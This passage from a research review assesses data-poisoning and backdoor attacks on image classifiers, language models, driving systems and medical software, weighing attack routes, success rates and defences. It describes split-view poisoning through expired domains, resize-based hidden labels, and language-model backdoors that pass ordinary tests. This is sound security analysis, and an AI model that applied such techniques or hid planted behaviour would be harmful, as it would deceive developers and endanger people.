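Both automated methods and human reviewers usually have more trouble with clean-label poisoning than with false labels. Levine and Feizi also designed a version of their vote for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. In this version, every model can learn from all the pictures, and only the labels have to stay in separate parts. It certified half of CIFAR-10's test pictures against more than 300 false labels, while the original certified half against nine inserted pictures. On traffic signs the numbers were 176 false labels and 20 inserted pictures. Koh and colleagues also found that when the developer filtered the data, an attack using only false labels did much less damage than their own attacks. In Khaddaj and colleagues' test of spectral signatures, however, the filter did better against the clean-label backdoor.

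The evidence doesn't establish that poisoning is harder to detect than evasion. Han and colleagues' 2026 comparison covers seven poisoning attacks and several filters, but no evasion attacks. Defences against evasion also have a poor record. Peri and colleagues cite work in which stronger attacks reduced accuracy to near zero against most defences that rely on hiding a network's gradients from the attacker. In both fields, defences that stopped existing attacks failed once attackers adapted to them.

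An evasion attacker can often test an altered input on a similar model, or on the system itself, and change it if it fails. A poisoner usually has to submit her examples before she knows which filter the developer will use or which pictures an expert will examine. If the developer has kept the data and confirmed a couple of poisoned examples, poisoning may well be easier to detect than evasion. Without confirmed examples, detection may be harder, since Deep k-NN and Meta-Sift missed most of the poisoned pictures in every CIFAR-10 test that Han and colleagues ran.

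Software tampering is easier to detect when a trusted copy of the program exists. A developer can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the publisher's. The same check can detect changes made to a data set after its owner approved it. It cannot detect a picture that was already poisoned when it arrived, because there is no clean version to compare it with.

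Hashes have the same weakness when a software supplier puts malicious code into the original program. But an analyst who suspects that program can read it, run it in isolation and look for the harmful instructions. A poisoned network has no such instructions, because the harm comes from small changes to many weights, and hundreds of ordinary-looking pictures may each have contributed a little to those changes.

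## Getting poisoned data into a training set, and how reliably it works

In the experiments on detection, the poisoned examples were already in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that hundreds of papers on poisoning start from this assumption without addressing how an attacker would put the examples there. The four main routes are to place material on web pages that developers scrape, submit it to a service that learns from its users, work for a company that collects or labels data, or publish a pre-trained model for others to build on. Researchers have measured scraping far more thoroughly than the other routes.

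### Expired web addresses and copies of Wikipedia

LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned images that developers use to train image models. Collections of this size are too expensive, and often too legally risky, to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures. The picture at an address can change after the list is published. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, someone else can buy the domain and choose which picture later developers download. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the developer see different pictures at the same address.

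"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each for no more than $60 a year by buying expired domains. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. To check that people still downloaded the older datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but sent no images in response.

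They also tested whether so few pictures could do any harm, using their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. After training, 60% of the attacks made the network misclassify a chosen picture as intended. In a second test, more than 90% of attacks made a filter for indecent images flag a chosen picture.

Nobody reviews the pictures in a collection like this individually, so poisoned ones don't have to look harmless. The best evidence that outsiders can reach training data therefore comes from data sets where an attacker has little need for clean-label poisoning.

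Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Developers usually train on periodic copies of it rather than on the live site. The copying process goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a false edit to be copied before editors remove it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without making any edits, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%. They don't expect anyone to achieve these figures, since Wikipedia bans vandals and limits how fast people can edit.

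The group warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now publish a cryptographic hash of each image. The group also updated the most popular download tool with an option to check these hashes. This option rejects any image that has changed since the maintainers listed it.

However, the check also discards many usable pictures, because most changes are harmless. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A developer who insisted on exact matches would lose the other 1.8 million, many of which had probably only been resized or compressed. Three large collections that appeared after the group first published its warning had no hashes.

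For Wikipedia, the group suggested holding each copy back for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors. Editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the encyclopedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that he doubted many attackers would bother with expired domains. He accepted that $60 would buy the addresses, but thought finding them and preparing suitable material would take more work than the result justified. His objection is reasonable if the attacker wants to spread false information, which people can do faster on social media. It is less convincing for an attacker who wants one particular model to make one particular mistake, though she would also need to know that the model's developers use the collection.

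### Closed data sets

The data used to train a braking system or a tumour detector differs greatly from scraped collections. Alina Oprea objected in The Economist that such systems usually learn from closed data sets, where human workers would notice poison. The magazine contrasted this with a 2017 experiment in which researchers used poisoned data to make a driving system's vision mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

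Her point about human workers holds for false labels but not for clean-label poisoning. Zeng and colleagues tested professional labellers, who missed most clean-label poisons even though, unlike ordinary labellers, they had instructions to look for poisoned images.

Her point about closed data is much stronger. Buying a domain or opening a user account doesn't let an attacker add data to a set that a company records and stores itself. The remaining possible attackers are employees, contractors, outside suppliers and the people whom the company records. A person in front of a camera can choose what to wear or hold up but can't adjust individual pixels in the file. Most clean-label attacks on image classifiers depend on pixel changes too faint for a camera to capture reliably from a real object.

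An attacker who became an employee or contractor could edit files. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that language-model developers often get data for later training from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that few researchers have studied whether this would work in practice. An insider may also have easier ways to do damage, such as changing labels or replacing the finished model, and companies already need controls against those.

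A closed data set offers less protection when the developer starts from someone else's model. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that only two built their systems without existing toolkits or platforms. Ten relied on machine-learning services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Some expected the provider to deal with attacks. A hospital could guard its own scans carefully and still build on a network trained on scraped pictures, or one its publisher had tampered with.

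However, poisoning a public model is a less direct way to attack a particular product. The attacker may not know which classes the developer will later train the model to recognise, and the developer's own clean data may weaken the fault. The single-target attacks on reused networks described earlier also required the attacker to add pictures to the data for the final task, which is the part best protected by keeping a data set closed.

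### Success rates under ordinary training

Poisoned examples may not work even if they get into the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four attacks under conditions close to those in the original papers, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials for each result and chose the target and the poisoned pictures at random.

| Attack | Close to original conditions | Random crops and flips, common training method | ResNet-18 network | Network pre-trained on separate data |
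|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 19% | 88% | 100% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 25% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 2% |

For the column on crops and flips, Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the original tests of feature collision and the polytope attack in two ways. They cropped, flipped and rescaled the pictures, and they replaced the training method, Adam, with stochastic gradient descent, which most developers of image networks use. When they changed the pictures but kept Adam, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and the polytope attack 37%, so most of the fall in success rates came from ordinary handling of the pictures. The paper's appendix gives the polytope attack's rate with both changes as 12% instead of 19%, but the fall is large either way.

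ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, is more typical of current practice than the small networks on which researchers first tested feature collision and the hidden trigger. The polytope attack is the exception in the table. Its original test used ResNet-18, and the attack did better when the network had been pre-trained on separate data, as it would be in real transfer learning.

Knowing the developer's network mattered more. When the attacker designed her pictures on one kind of network and the developer used another, feature collision succeeded 4% of the time, the polytope attack 16% and the hidden trigger 2%.

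Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether an attack would still work on a new view of its target, which matters to anyone trying to get a particular face or bag past a camera. When they mirrored the target picture, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7% and the polytope attack's from 88% to 40%. The networks had not trained on flipped pictures, so the test may somewhat overstate how fragile the attacks are. But a new photograph would also differ in light and angle, and the group concluded that attacks on a single target pose less of a threat in the physical world than earlier papers had suggested.

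"Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?" proposed a standard test for later attacks, which limits changes to 8 brightness levels per pixel. On CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with 500 of the 50,000 pictures poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, the kind of network the attacker had, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Every other attack averaged less than 3%. In transfer learning, with 25 of 2,500 pictures poisoned, bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time on a network the attacker knew and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones.

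An attacker with more resources can succeed more often. Feature collision worked 69% of the time against networks the attacker hadn't seen when she poisoned 250 of the 2,500 training pictures and designed them using several networks at once. But a tenth of the training data is a lot for an outsider to control.

More recent tests give higher figures for gradient matching. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes classified as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training data, trained eight networks for every attack, and succeeded 79% of the time on average. Han and colleagues reported 95% in 2026, though they allowed changes of up to 16 levels. Xu's group trained each network for 40 passes through the data instead of 200 and assumed that the attacker knew the data, the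 type of network and the training method, so 79% is closer to a worst case than to what an outsider could expect.

Success also varied widely between targets. The attack succeeded in all eight networks for 59% of the 900 combinations of airplane and wrong class, but less than 40% of the time for another 17%. Xu and colleagues could predict much of this variation without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and counted how often each picture was classified correctly over the course of training. Attacks on pictures that the networks often misclassified succeeded about 94% of the time. For pictures classified correctly almost throughout training, the rate was as low as 47%, depending on the wrong class the attacker wanted.

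This helps an attacker who doesn't care which picture the network gets wrong, because she can choose an easy one. An attacker who needs the system to misread her own face can't switch to an easier target. A developer can run the same calculation to find which inputs most need protection.

### Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters

Papers on image classifiers usually report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that this can mislead, because an attack's success at a given percentage can depend heavily on the size of the data set. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and increased the data set from 500 images to 50,000, the polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the label-consistent backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

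Souly and colleagues argue that the success of poisoning a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt.

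The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

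The result does not show whether poisoned documents would pass inspection. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen word fragments. Anyone who opened one would see the gibberish, and software that looks for improbable text would probably flag it too.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

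Harmful behaviour seems to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an attempt to plant a hidden backdoor in a language model that can operate other software. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data did not prevent it, so the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. The threshold was several times larger than 250, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because this experiment added the poison while further training an existing model, not while training one from scratch.

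The findings on language models and image classifiers may be compatible, because clean data probably dilute poison only when both concern the same subject, as with Nightshade. A rare trigger phrase appears in almost no clean documents, whereas every clean picture of an airplane helps a network classify a target airplane correctly. That would explain why, in both cases, the poisoned percentage of the whole data set is a poor guide to whether an attack will work.

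Even a small number of poisoned examples may be hard to get into a training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class, so an attacker who controlled one popular website could supply about a tenth of the pictures in a class. In a data set with 1,000 classes, that is 0.01% of the total, far less than most image attacks have used.

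Anthropic argues that attackers are limited much more by whether they can get their material into the training data than by how many examples they need. An attacker who knew that developers would collect one of her web pages could add more poisoned examples by making the page longer.

### What organisations fear and what has happened

As evidence of industry's fears, Schwarzschild and colleagues cite 28 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft. The interviewers asked each organisation which attack on machine learning would affect it most. Ten named poisoning, six model theft, four backdoors and two evasion by altered digital inputs. The published counts for all attacks add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one. None chose evasion with altered physical objects, and Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because none had cars or drones. Five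 of the organisations worked in healthcare and two in banking.

Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst considered such attacks futuristic compared with fraudulent emails and malware. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought the preference for poisoning might be partly due to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users taught it to post abuse.

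*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a larger survey of people who build these systems, reports that both evasion and poisoning occur in practice. It also found that practitioners who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because the way they used their system made the attack infeasible. This is broadly Oprea's argument, made here by people who know what access outsiders have to their data.

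Published cases differ a great deal in what they establish.

| Case | What happened | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, and the spam filter and malware classifier in NIST's list | Outsiders fed harmful material to systems that kept learning from new data | Confirmed attacks on systems in use |
| Nightshade | Artists downloaded a tool that poisons their own pictures | Activism; downloads do not show that any commercial image generator changed |
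| The Pravda network | Its operators placed manipulated content in open sources | A confirmed influence operation; placing content does not show that it altered a model's training |
| Expired domains and Wikipedia copies | Carlini and colleagues measured how much data an attacker could control | A demonstration of access; they poisoned only their own copy of the data |
| Backdoors in language models | Souly and colleagues and *SilentCall* poisoned models for research | Laboratory demonstrations |

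None of the confirmed attacks in the table involved a vehicle or a medical device.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks through expired domains by searching LAION-400M and an older dataset for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one clear match, whose new owner was replacing every image with an advertisement, and no sign of poisoning. In a talk on the same research, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) said there were "almost no 'real' attacks" despite some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, which covers both evasion and poisoning.

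A successful attack might go unreported because backdoored language models, like backdoored image classifiers, can pass ordinary tests. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes language models that were pretrained on data that included poisoned text and then went through several more stages of training. When tested afterwards on ordinary requests for computer commands, none of the models produced the planted behaviour, and they were as capable as clean ones.

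The lack of known clean-label attacks on safety-critical systems is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. It would be stronger evidence if companies routinely traced unexplained errors back to their training data, but only three of the 25 organisations that answered Siva Kumar and colleagues' question said they secured their machine-learning systems at all. However, the stealth of poisoning is not evidence that it is happening, because an attack that leaves no trace looks the same from outside as no attack.

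## Vehicles that drive or assist the driver

No confirmed poisoning attack has involved a vehicle, so the evidence that poisoning threatens cars comes from experiments. Researchers have usually poisoned one part of a driving system and tested it on recordings. How far a result applies to a car on the road depends on whether the poisoned training data was correctly labeled, whether the attack needed a trigger, where the researchers tested it, and whether the whole vehicle or only one component would have failed.

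### From the road to the training set

A car that drives itself or assists the driver typically uses several trained networks. One might find lane markings in camera pictures, another might locate vehicles with a laser scanner (lidar), and a third might predict where those vehicles will go. Developers improve these networks in a cycle. Cars record their surroundings, software picks out unusual scenes, people or other networks label them, and the developers retrain the networks and send the new versions to the cars wirelessly.

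| Stage | What happens | Who could add or alter examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Test cars or customers' cars store camera, laser and movement data | An outsider who places an object or drives in a particular way where the cars record |
| Selection | Software and engineers keep scenes that are rare or that the current version handles badly | An insider; an outsider only by staging a scene that looks worth keeping |
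| Labelling by people | Staff or contractors mark vehicles, pedestrians and lanes | A labelling firm or its workers |
| Labelling by other models | A larger network, often too slow to run in a car, proposes labels | The supplier of that network, or someone who poisoned its training data |
| Retraining | Developers update the networks, sometimes using public data or a model from elsewhere | The publisher of the data or model, or an outside firm that does the training |
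| Update over the air | The developer sends the new version to the fleet | An insider, who could replace the model without poisoning any data |

Parsons and Li (2026) point out in *Mirage* that when companies label their own recordings, outsiders have no obvious way to change the labels but can still influence what the recording cars encounter on the road. Data poisoned this way would normally have correct labels, because honest annotators would mark whatever was there, but it couldn't include the faint pixel changes that most clean-label attacks need.

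Selecting rare scenes for training could help or hinder such an attacker. An odd object by the roadside may be more likely to end up in the training set than another hour of empty motorway, but an engineer may also be more likely to look at it.

A labelling firm has much better access because it handles the files themselves. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) write in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* that developers of self-driving cars commonly use such firms, and they consider a malicious one the most natural attacker. They are a different team from the Han and colleagues who built the SAGE filter.

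### Road signs and lane markings

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested the first published backdoor attack, *BadNets*, on a network that finds and classifies American road signs. They pasted a small picture of a sticker onto stop signs in the training images and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs. Across the three stickers they tried, the trained networks classified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They assumed the attacker was a firm hired to train the network, which would control the whole training process, including the labels.

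Average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of the clean network's 90%, but in the version with a picture of a bomb on the sticker, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%. A developer who checked each kind of sign separately would probably have noticed the drop.

Gu and colleagues also put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used a single photograph and did not involve a car.

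The fault partly survived further training. When the group retrained the last layers of a poisoned network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 75% on ordinary signs but 62% on signs with the sticker. In an unpoisoned network, the sticker lowered accuracy only from 73% to 70%. After retraining, the sticker caused more errors in general but no longer produced the answer the attacker had chosen. A carmaker that adapts someone else's poisoned model could inherit a weaker version of the fault.

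Han, Yang and colleagues tested a similar attack on a moving vehicle. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones in a particular arrangement, which made lane-detection networks detect the road as bending the wrong way. In one variant, they added cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training pictures and labelled the lane lines falsely. Even with 20 poisoned pictures, four kinds of lane detector gave directions that were 16 to 25 degrees off, on average, when the cones were present, compared with about 3 degrees at most for clean networks. A car that travelled 10 metres on a heading 20 degrees off would end up 3.4 metres to one side, almost the width of a lane.

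In the other variant, the labels appear to match the full-size pictures. The attack relies on training software shrinking large pictures before the network receives them. The attacker alters a picture of a right-hand bend so slightly that people still see a right-hand bend, but the shrunken version shows a left-hand bend with the cones beside it. The network therefore receives a left-hand bend labelled as a right-hand bend. This variant produced average errors of 21 to 35 degrees.

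Unlike the clean-label methods described earlier, this one gives the network wrongly labelled pictures, but the error is not visible at full size. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the developer could expose it by inspecting the pictures after shrinking, though they doubt that labelling firms would do so. The attacker must edit the files and either know how the developer shrinks them or prepare separate pictures for each common shrinking method.

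The researchers tested their attacks on a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle. With the cones in view, the ground vehicle's network mistook a right turn for a left turn, so the vehicle turned left and hit trees beside the road. The researchers present pictures and videos of these drives but no success rate. The drives are still good evidence that a fault planted in training data can affect the steering when nothing else in the vehicle overrides it.

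### Laser scanners

Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and a detector network draws boxes around objects in the resulting point cloud. According to Parsons and Li, nearly all earlier backdoor attacks on these detectors needed false labels, but theirs does not. They added a cluster of points to a car in each of 16 laser scans, out of 3,260 from the public KITTI collection, and left the label "car" unchanged. When they later added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists, the detector missed the original object and reported a car nearby 73% of the time.

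A control experiment makes the result less impressive. Parsons and Li repeated the attack with a cluster of the same size but with randomly placed points. The detector reported a car less often, 42% of the time, but it failed to recognise the pedestrian or cyclist 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the carefully designed cluster. Their main comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned detector shown the same clusters, so it can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of covering a person with a thousand extra points.

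These results all come from recordings, with one training run each, and Parsons and Li leave open whether the attack would work with a real object. The cluster starts as a ball two metres across, and smaller clusters were much less effective. An outsider would struggle to carry an object that size past recording cars unnoticed, though a smaller reflective object might conceivably produce similar points.

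*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) tested a physical trigger, a reflective plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sticker on a car's rear window. The researchers poisoned 15% of the training data by adding a simulated plate and shrinking the labelled box around the car. For testing, they recorded about 500 samples of a real car carrying the real plate, at various distances and angles. Three poisoned lidar detectors drew shrunken boxes, with reported success rates of 90% to 94%. With similar stickers made of paper, the rate was only about 50%, which suggests that results from simulated triggers can't be assumed to hold on the road.

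### Predicting what other drivers will do

A prediction network learns from pairs of recordings. The first shows how vehicles moved for a couple of seconds, and the second shows where one of them went next and serves as the label, so no annotator is needed. An attacker with access to the files can replace the second recording with a false path.

Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, used a braking car as the trigger for a backdoor. In one experiment they changed 5% of the training scenes so that the path to be predicted also ended in sharp braking. When the trigger car braked, the network's predicted path for another vehicle was on average 6.7 metres from the real path, compared with 3.5 metres for a clean network. The attack worked even when the braking car was behind the other vehicle, where it should have had little influence.

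Messaoud and colleagues add that an attacker could create the examples by recording her own driving, though they did not test this. The examples would be genuine, with correct labels and no edited files. But 5% of the study's training set is about 1,600 scenes, and an attacker would have to stage a great many manoeuvres near recording cars to reach a similar share of a carmaker's much larger collection.

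A car's position alone made a poor trigger, because ordinary cars were often in the same place without the planted response. The network then confused normal scenes with triggered ones, and its predictions for normal scenes got worse. An attacker therefore needs to use a rare manoeuvre, which makes the trigger less likely to be activated by accident but also gives the developer something to look for.

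Data of this kind may be easier to audit than photographs. Messaoud and colleagues grouped similar future paths and calculated how many an inspector would need to check in each group. If half the paths in a group are planted, seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. In a set of 9,041 scenes, fewer than 200 checks were enough when 5% were poisoned, assuming the inspector can recognise a planted path.

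Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, tried to make poisoned training data pass inspection. They gave a nearby car a false future path, then bent the lanes on the map until the path appeared to follow the road. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the path on the altered map, but could detect the change by comparing the map with the actual road. With 5% of the data poisoned, between 74% and 93% of attacks moved the prediction by more than a metre, depending on the network and how they measured the error.

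Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call the attack unnoticeable, which fits only some of their results. One network's average error on ordinary scenes rose from 0.66 to 0.75 metres in the best case for the attacker. Another's roughly doubled, from 0.70 metres to between 1.39 and 1.56, and a developer would be unlikely to release that network.

### Networks that handle the whole drive

Many newer designs replace the chain of separate components with larger networks. An end-to-end system uses one trained model to turn sensor data into a driving decision. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor in such a system, triggered by the coordinated movement of several other cars. The attacker needs drivers for those cars but doesn't have to put anything else on the road.

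Vision-language models answer questions about camera images. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) targets one such model, DriveVLM, using graffiti in the scene and phrases in another language as triggers. It tests the attack on recorded street scenes and counts how often a trigger produces the planted answer. A wrong answer affects safety only if the car acts on it, and question-answering tests can't show whether it would.

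*BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on video world models, which predict what the car's surroundings will look like in the next few moments. The attacker adds poisoned videos to the data a developer uses to fine-tune the model. When the trigger is present, the model is meant to predict a clear road even if there is an obstacle ahead, so that the car's path planner doesn't avoid it. The attacker doesn't change the labels for driving actions, but erasing an obstacle from later frames amounts to false labeling because the model learns to predict those frames.

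### What the rest of the car can absorb

The experiments with reported results differ widely in how close they come to a real failure.

| Experiment | Were the labels correct? | Trigger | Where tested | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | No | Sticker on a sign | Collected pictures and one photograph of a real sign | Sign detector |
| Han and colleagues, lane detection | No in one variant; in the other, only before shrinking | Two traffic cones | Recordings and two test vehicles | Lane detector; one vehicle hit trees |
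| Chaturvedi and colleagues | No | Reflective plate | Recordings of a real plate on a car | Lidar detectors and a camera-lidar detector |
| Parsons and Li | Yes | Cluster of laser points | Recordings with simulated points | Lidar detectors |
| Messaoud and colleagues | No | Braking car | Recordings | Path predictor |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Only according to an altered map | Movement of a nearby car | Recordings | Path predictor |

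Every attack in the table needs a trigger, so none supports the premise that poisoning acts on unaltered inputs. The need for a trigger is less reassuring on a road than at a staffed security desk, because cones and braking cars are normal on roads and nobody inspects a scene before a car drives through it. Even so, someone has to stage the trigger or it has to occur by chance.

Most of the experiments also left out the parts of a car that could correct the error. A car normally classifies an object many times as it approaches. If it acts on a sign only when at least three of five pictures agree, and the errors are independent, a fault that misclassifies 7% of pictures would cause a wrong decision about 0.3% of the time. Feature collision's success rate fell to 7% when Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target, so an attack on one particular picture might well fail under this rule.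 A fault that misclassifies 90% of pictures, as the yellow sticker did, would cause a wrong decision about 99% of the time. Tracking over several frames therefore protects well against a fragile attack but very little against a reliable trigger that stays in view.

A second sensor helps only if it measures something relevant. Lidar can detect a pedestrian the camera has missed, but usually not the meaning of a sign. A detailed map can help by showing that a junction has a stop sign or that the road bends right, if the map is up to date and the car uses it.

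The danger also depends on the kind of error. If a lidar detector misclassifies a pedestrian as a car, the vehicle still has an obstacle to avoid, although it may predict the obstacle's movement incorrectly. Missing the pedestrian entirely is more dangerous, though separate emergency braking may still stop the car if it detects the person by other means. Emergency braking is less useful after a missed stop sign, where the danger may be a vehicle approaching from the side, or when a lane detection error steers the car towards oncoming traffic and leaves little time to stop.

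### When the safeguards share the fault

A second sensor doesn't provide an independent check if one network combines the data from both. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested their reflective plate on MVX-Net, which learns from camera pictures and lidar scans together. They put the trigger in the training scans but not in the matching camera pictures. They reported a success rate of 96%, no lower than for detectors that used lidar alone. The clean pictures offered no protection because the network had learned to give the false answer whenever the planted lidar pattern was present.

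Separate networks can share a fault too. If a camera network and a lidar network both learn from labels produced by the same larger model, both can learn that model's systematic errors. If each network normally misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in a million cases. But if the same trigger makes each network fail 90% of the time, both would fail together at least 80% of the time when the trigger is present.

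If a prediction network is poisoned, the cameras and scanners may all agree on where another vehicle is while the car plans for a movement that won't happen. Comparing sensors can't reveal the error until the other vehicle has moved, and by then emergency braking may be the only protection. World models could fail in the same way, and the attack in *BadDreamer* is designed to make them do so.

Cars also share software, so a planted fault is present in every vehicle that has received the same version, whereas a random hardware fault usually affects one vehicle at a time. One trigger on a busy road could affect every such car that passes, without the attacker having to target a particular one. The closest equivalent to an attack without a trigger would be a fault tied to a particular junction, where many cars from the fleet approach the same sign in the same lane. Changes in light, weather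 and distance would still make this much harder than attacking a single stored picture.

The same sharing helps the developer once the fault appears. A mistake that several cars make at the same place is easier to investigate than a single unexplained error, provided the cars kept recordings of it. The developer can also restore an older version to the whole fleet with an over-the-air update, but this works only if that version predates the poisoning.

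## Medical devices and clinical software

A carmaker can compare recordings from every car that made the same mistake. Hospitals find it harder to compare cases because privacy laws restrict how they share patients' records, and a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for years. Medical software also often learns from small data sets. However, hospitals control how their data is collected more tightly than carmakers can when cars record on public roads, and a doctor or pharmacist usually sees the software's output before anyone acts on it.

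### Why medicine can favour an attacker

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, drew on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks on medical systems. They analyzed threats and ran no experiments. Most of their hypothetical attackers are insiders, such as radiology technicians and data analysts, who can add training examples without breaking into anything.

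Small data sets make poisoning easier. Abtahi and colleagues put the size of specialised imaging collections at 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, so 250 poisoned pictures could make up as much as 2.5% of the data. Developers with so few examples often retrain only the last layer of a public network, and a single poisoned picture was enough to mislead the dog-and-fish classifier when it was retrained this way. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes similar reuse of language models, which clinical researchers adapt to summarise notes or extract information from records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned commercial model could affect 50 to 200 institutions.

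Tests also include few cases of rare conditions. Suppose a developer tests a scan reader on 2,000 patients, four of whom have a rare cancer. A fault that makes the software miss half of such cancers would add about two errors and lower overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Even if the developer checked that cancer separately, there would be only four results, and the faulty software would have a 6% chance of getting all four right.

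Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy laws, including HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe, discourage hospitals from looking for suspicious patterns across patients. They acknowledge that both laws allow some security analysis and describe the obstacles as practical ones that hospitals could overcome. Federated learning adds another obstacle, because participating hospitals cannot inspect each other's records. Based on expert judgement rather than measurements, the group estimates that most of its hypothetical attacks would go undetected for at least six months, and one on organ allocation for three to five years.

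Their opening example is a radiology system that misses early lung cancers mainly in certain demographic groups. This fault may be easier to detect than they suggest when they argue that people would mistake the errors for a known health disparity. If the affected group has 10% of the cancers, and the software finds 60% of those and 90% of the rest, it would find 87% overall. That might seem acceptable, but a test on 100 cancers from the affected group would show a gap of about 30 points. The developer would then have good reason to fix the fault, though they might never learn that someone had planted it.

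### What stands in the attacker's way

A hospital's archive is usually closed, so outsiders cannot easily add a scan. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020), a survey, states that directly manipulating medical training data may be difficult or impossible in some cases.

Developers usually have to show regulators that a device works on real patients, and they may test it at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Like other accuracy tests, these tests should reveal poisoning that causes widespread errors, but probably not poisoning that affects one patient or takes effect only when a trigger is present.

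An insider who can edit files and wants to harm a particular patient could change that patient's scan or prescription, which is simpler than poisoning a model's training data. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants to affect many future patients, perhaps for money. Abtahi and colleagues suggest, as possible attackers, insurers that want to pay fewer claims and drug companies that want doctors to prescribe their products, though they cite no case of either.

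### Poisoned records and warfarin doses

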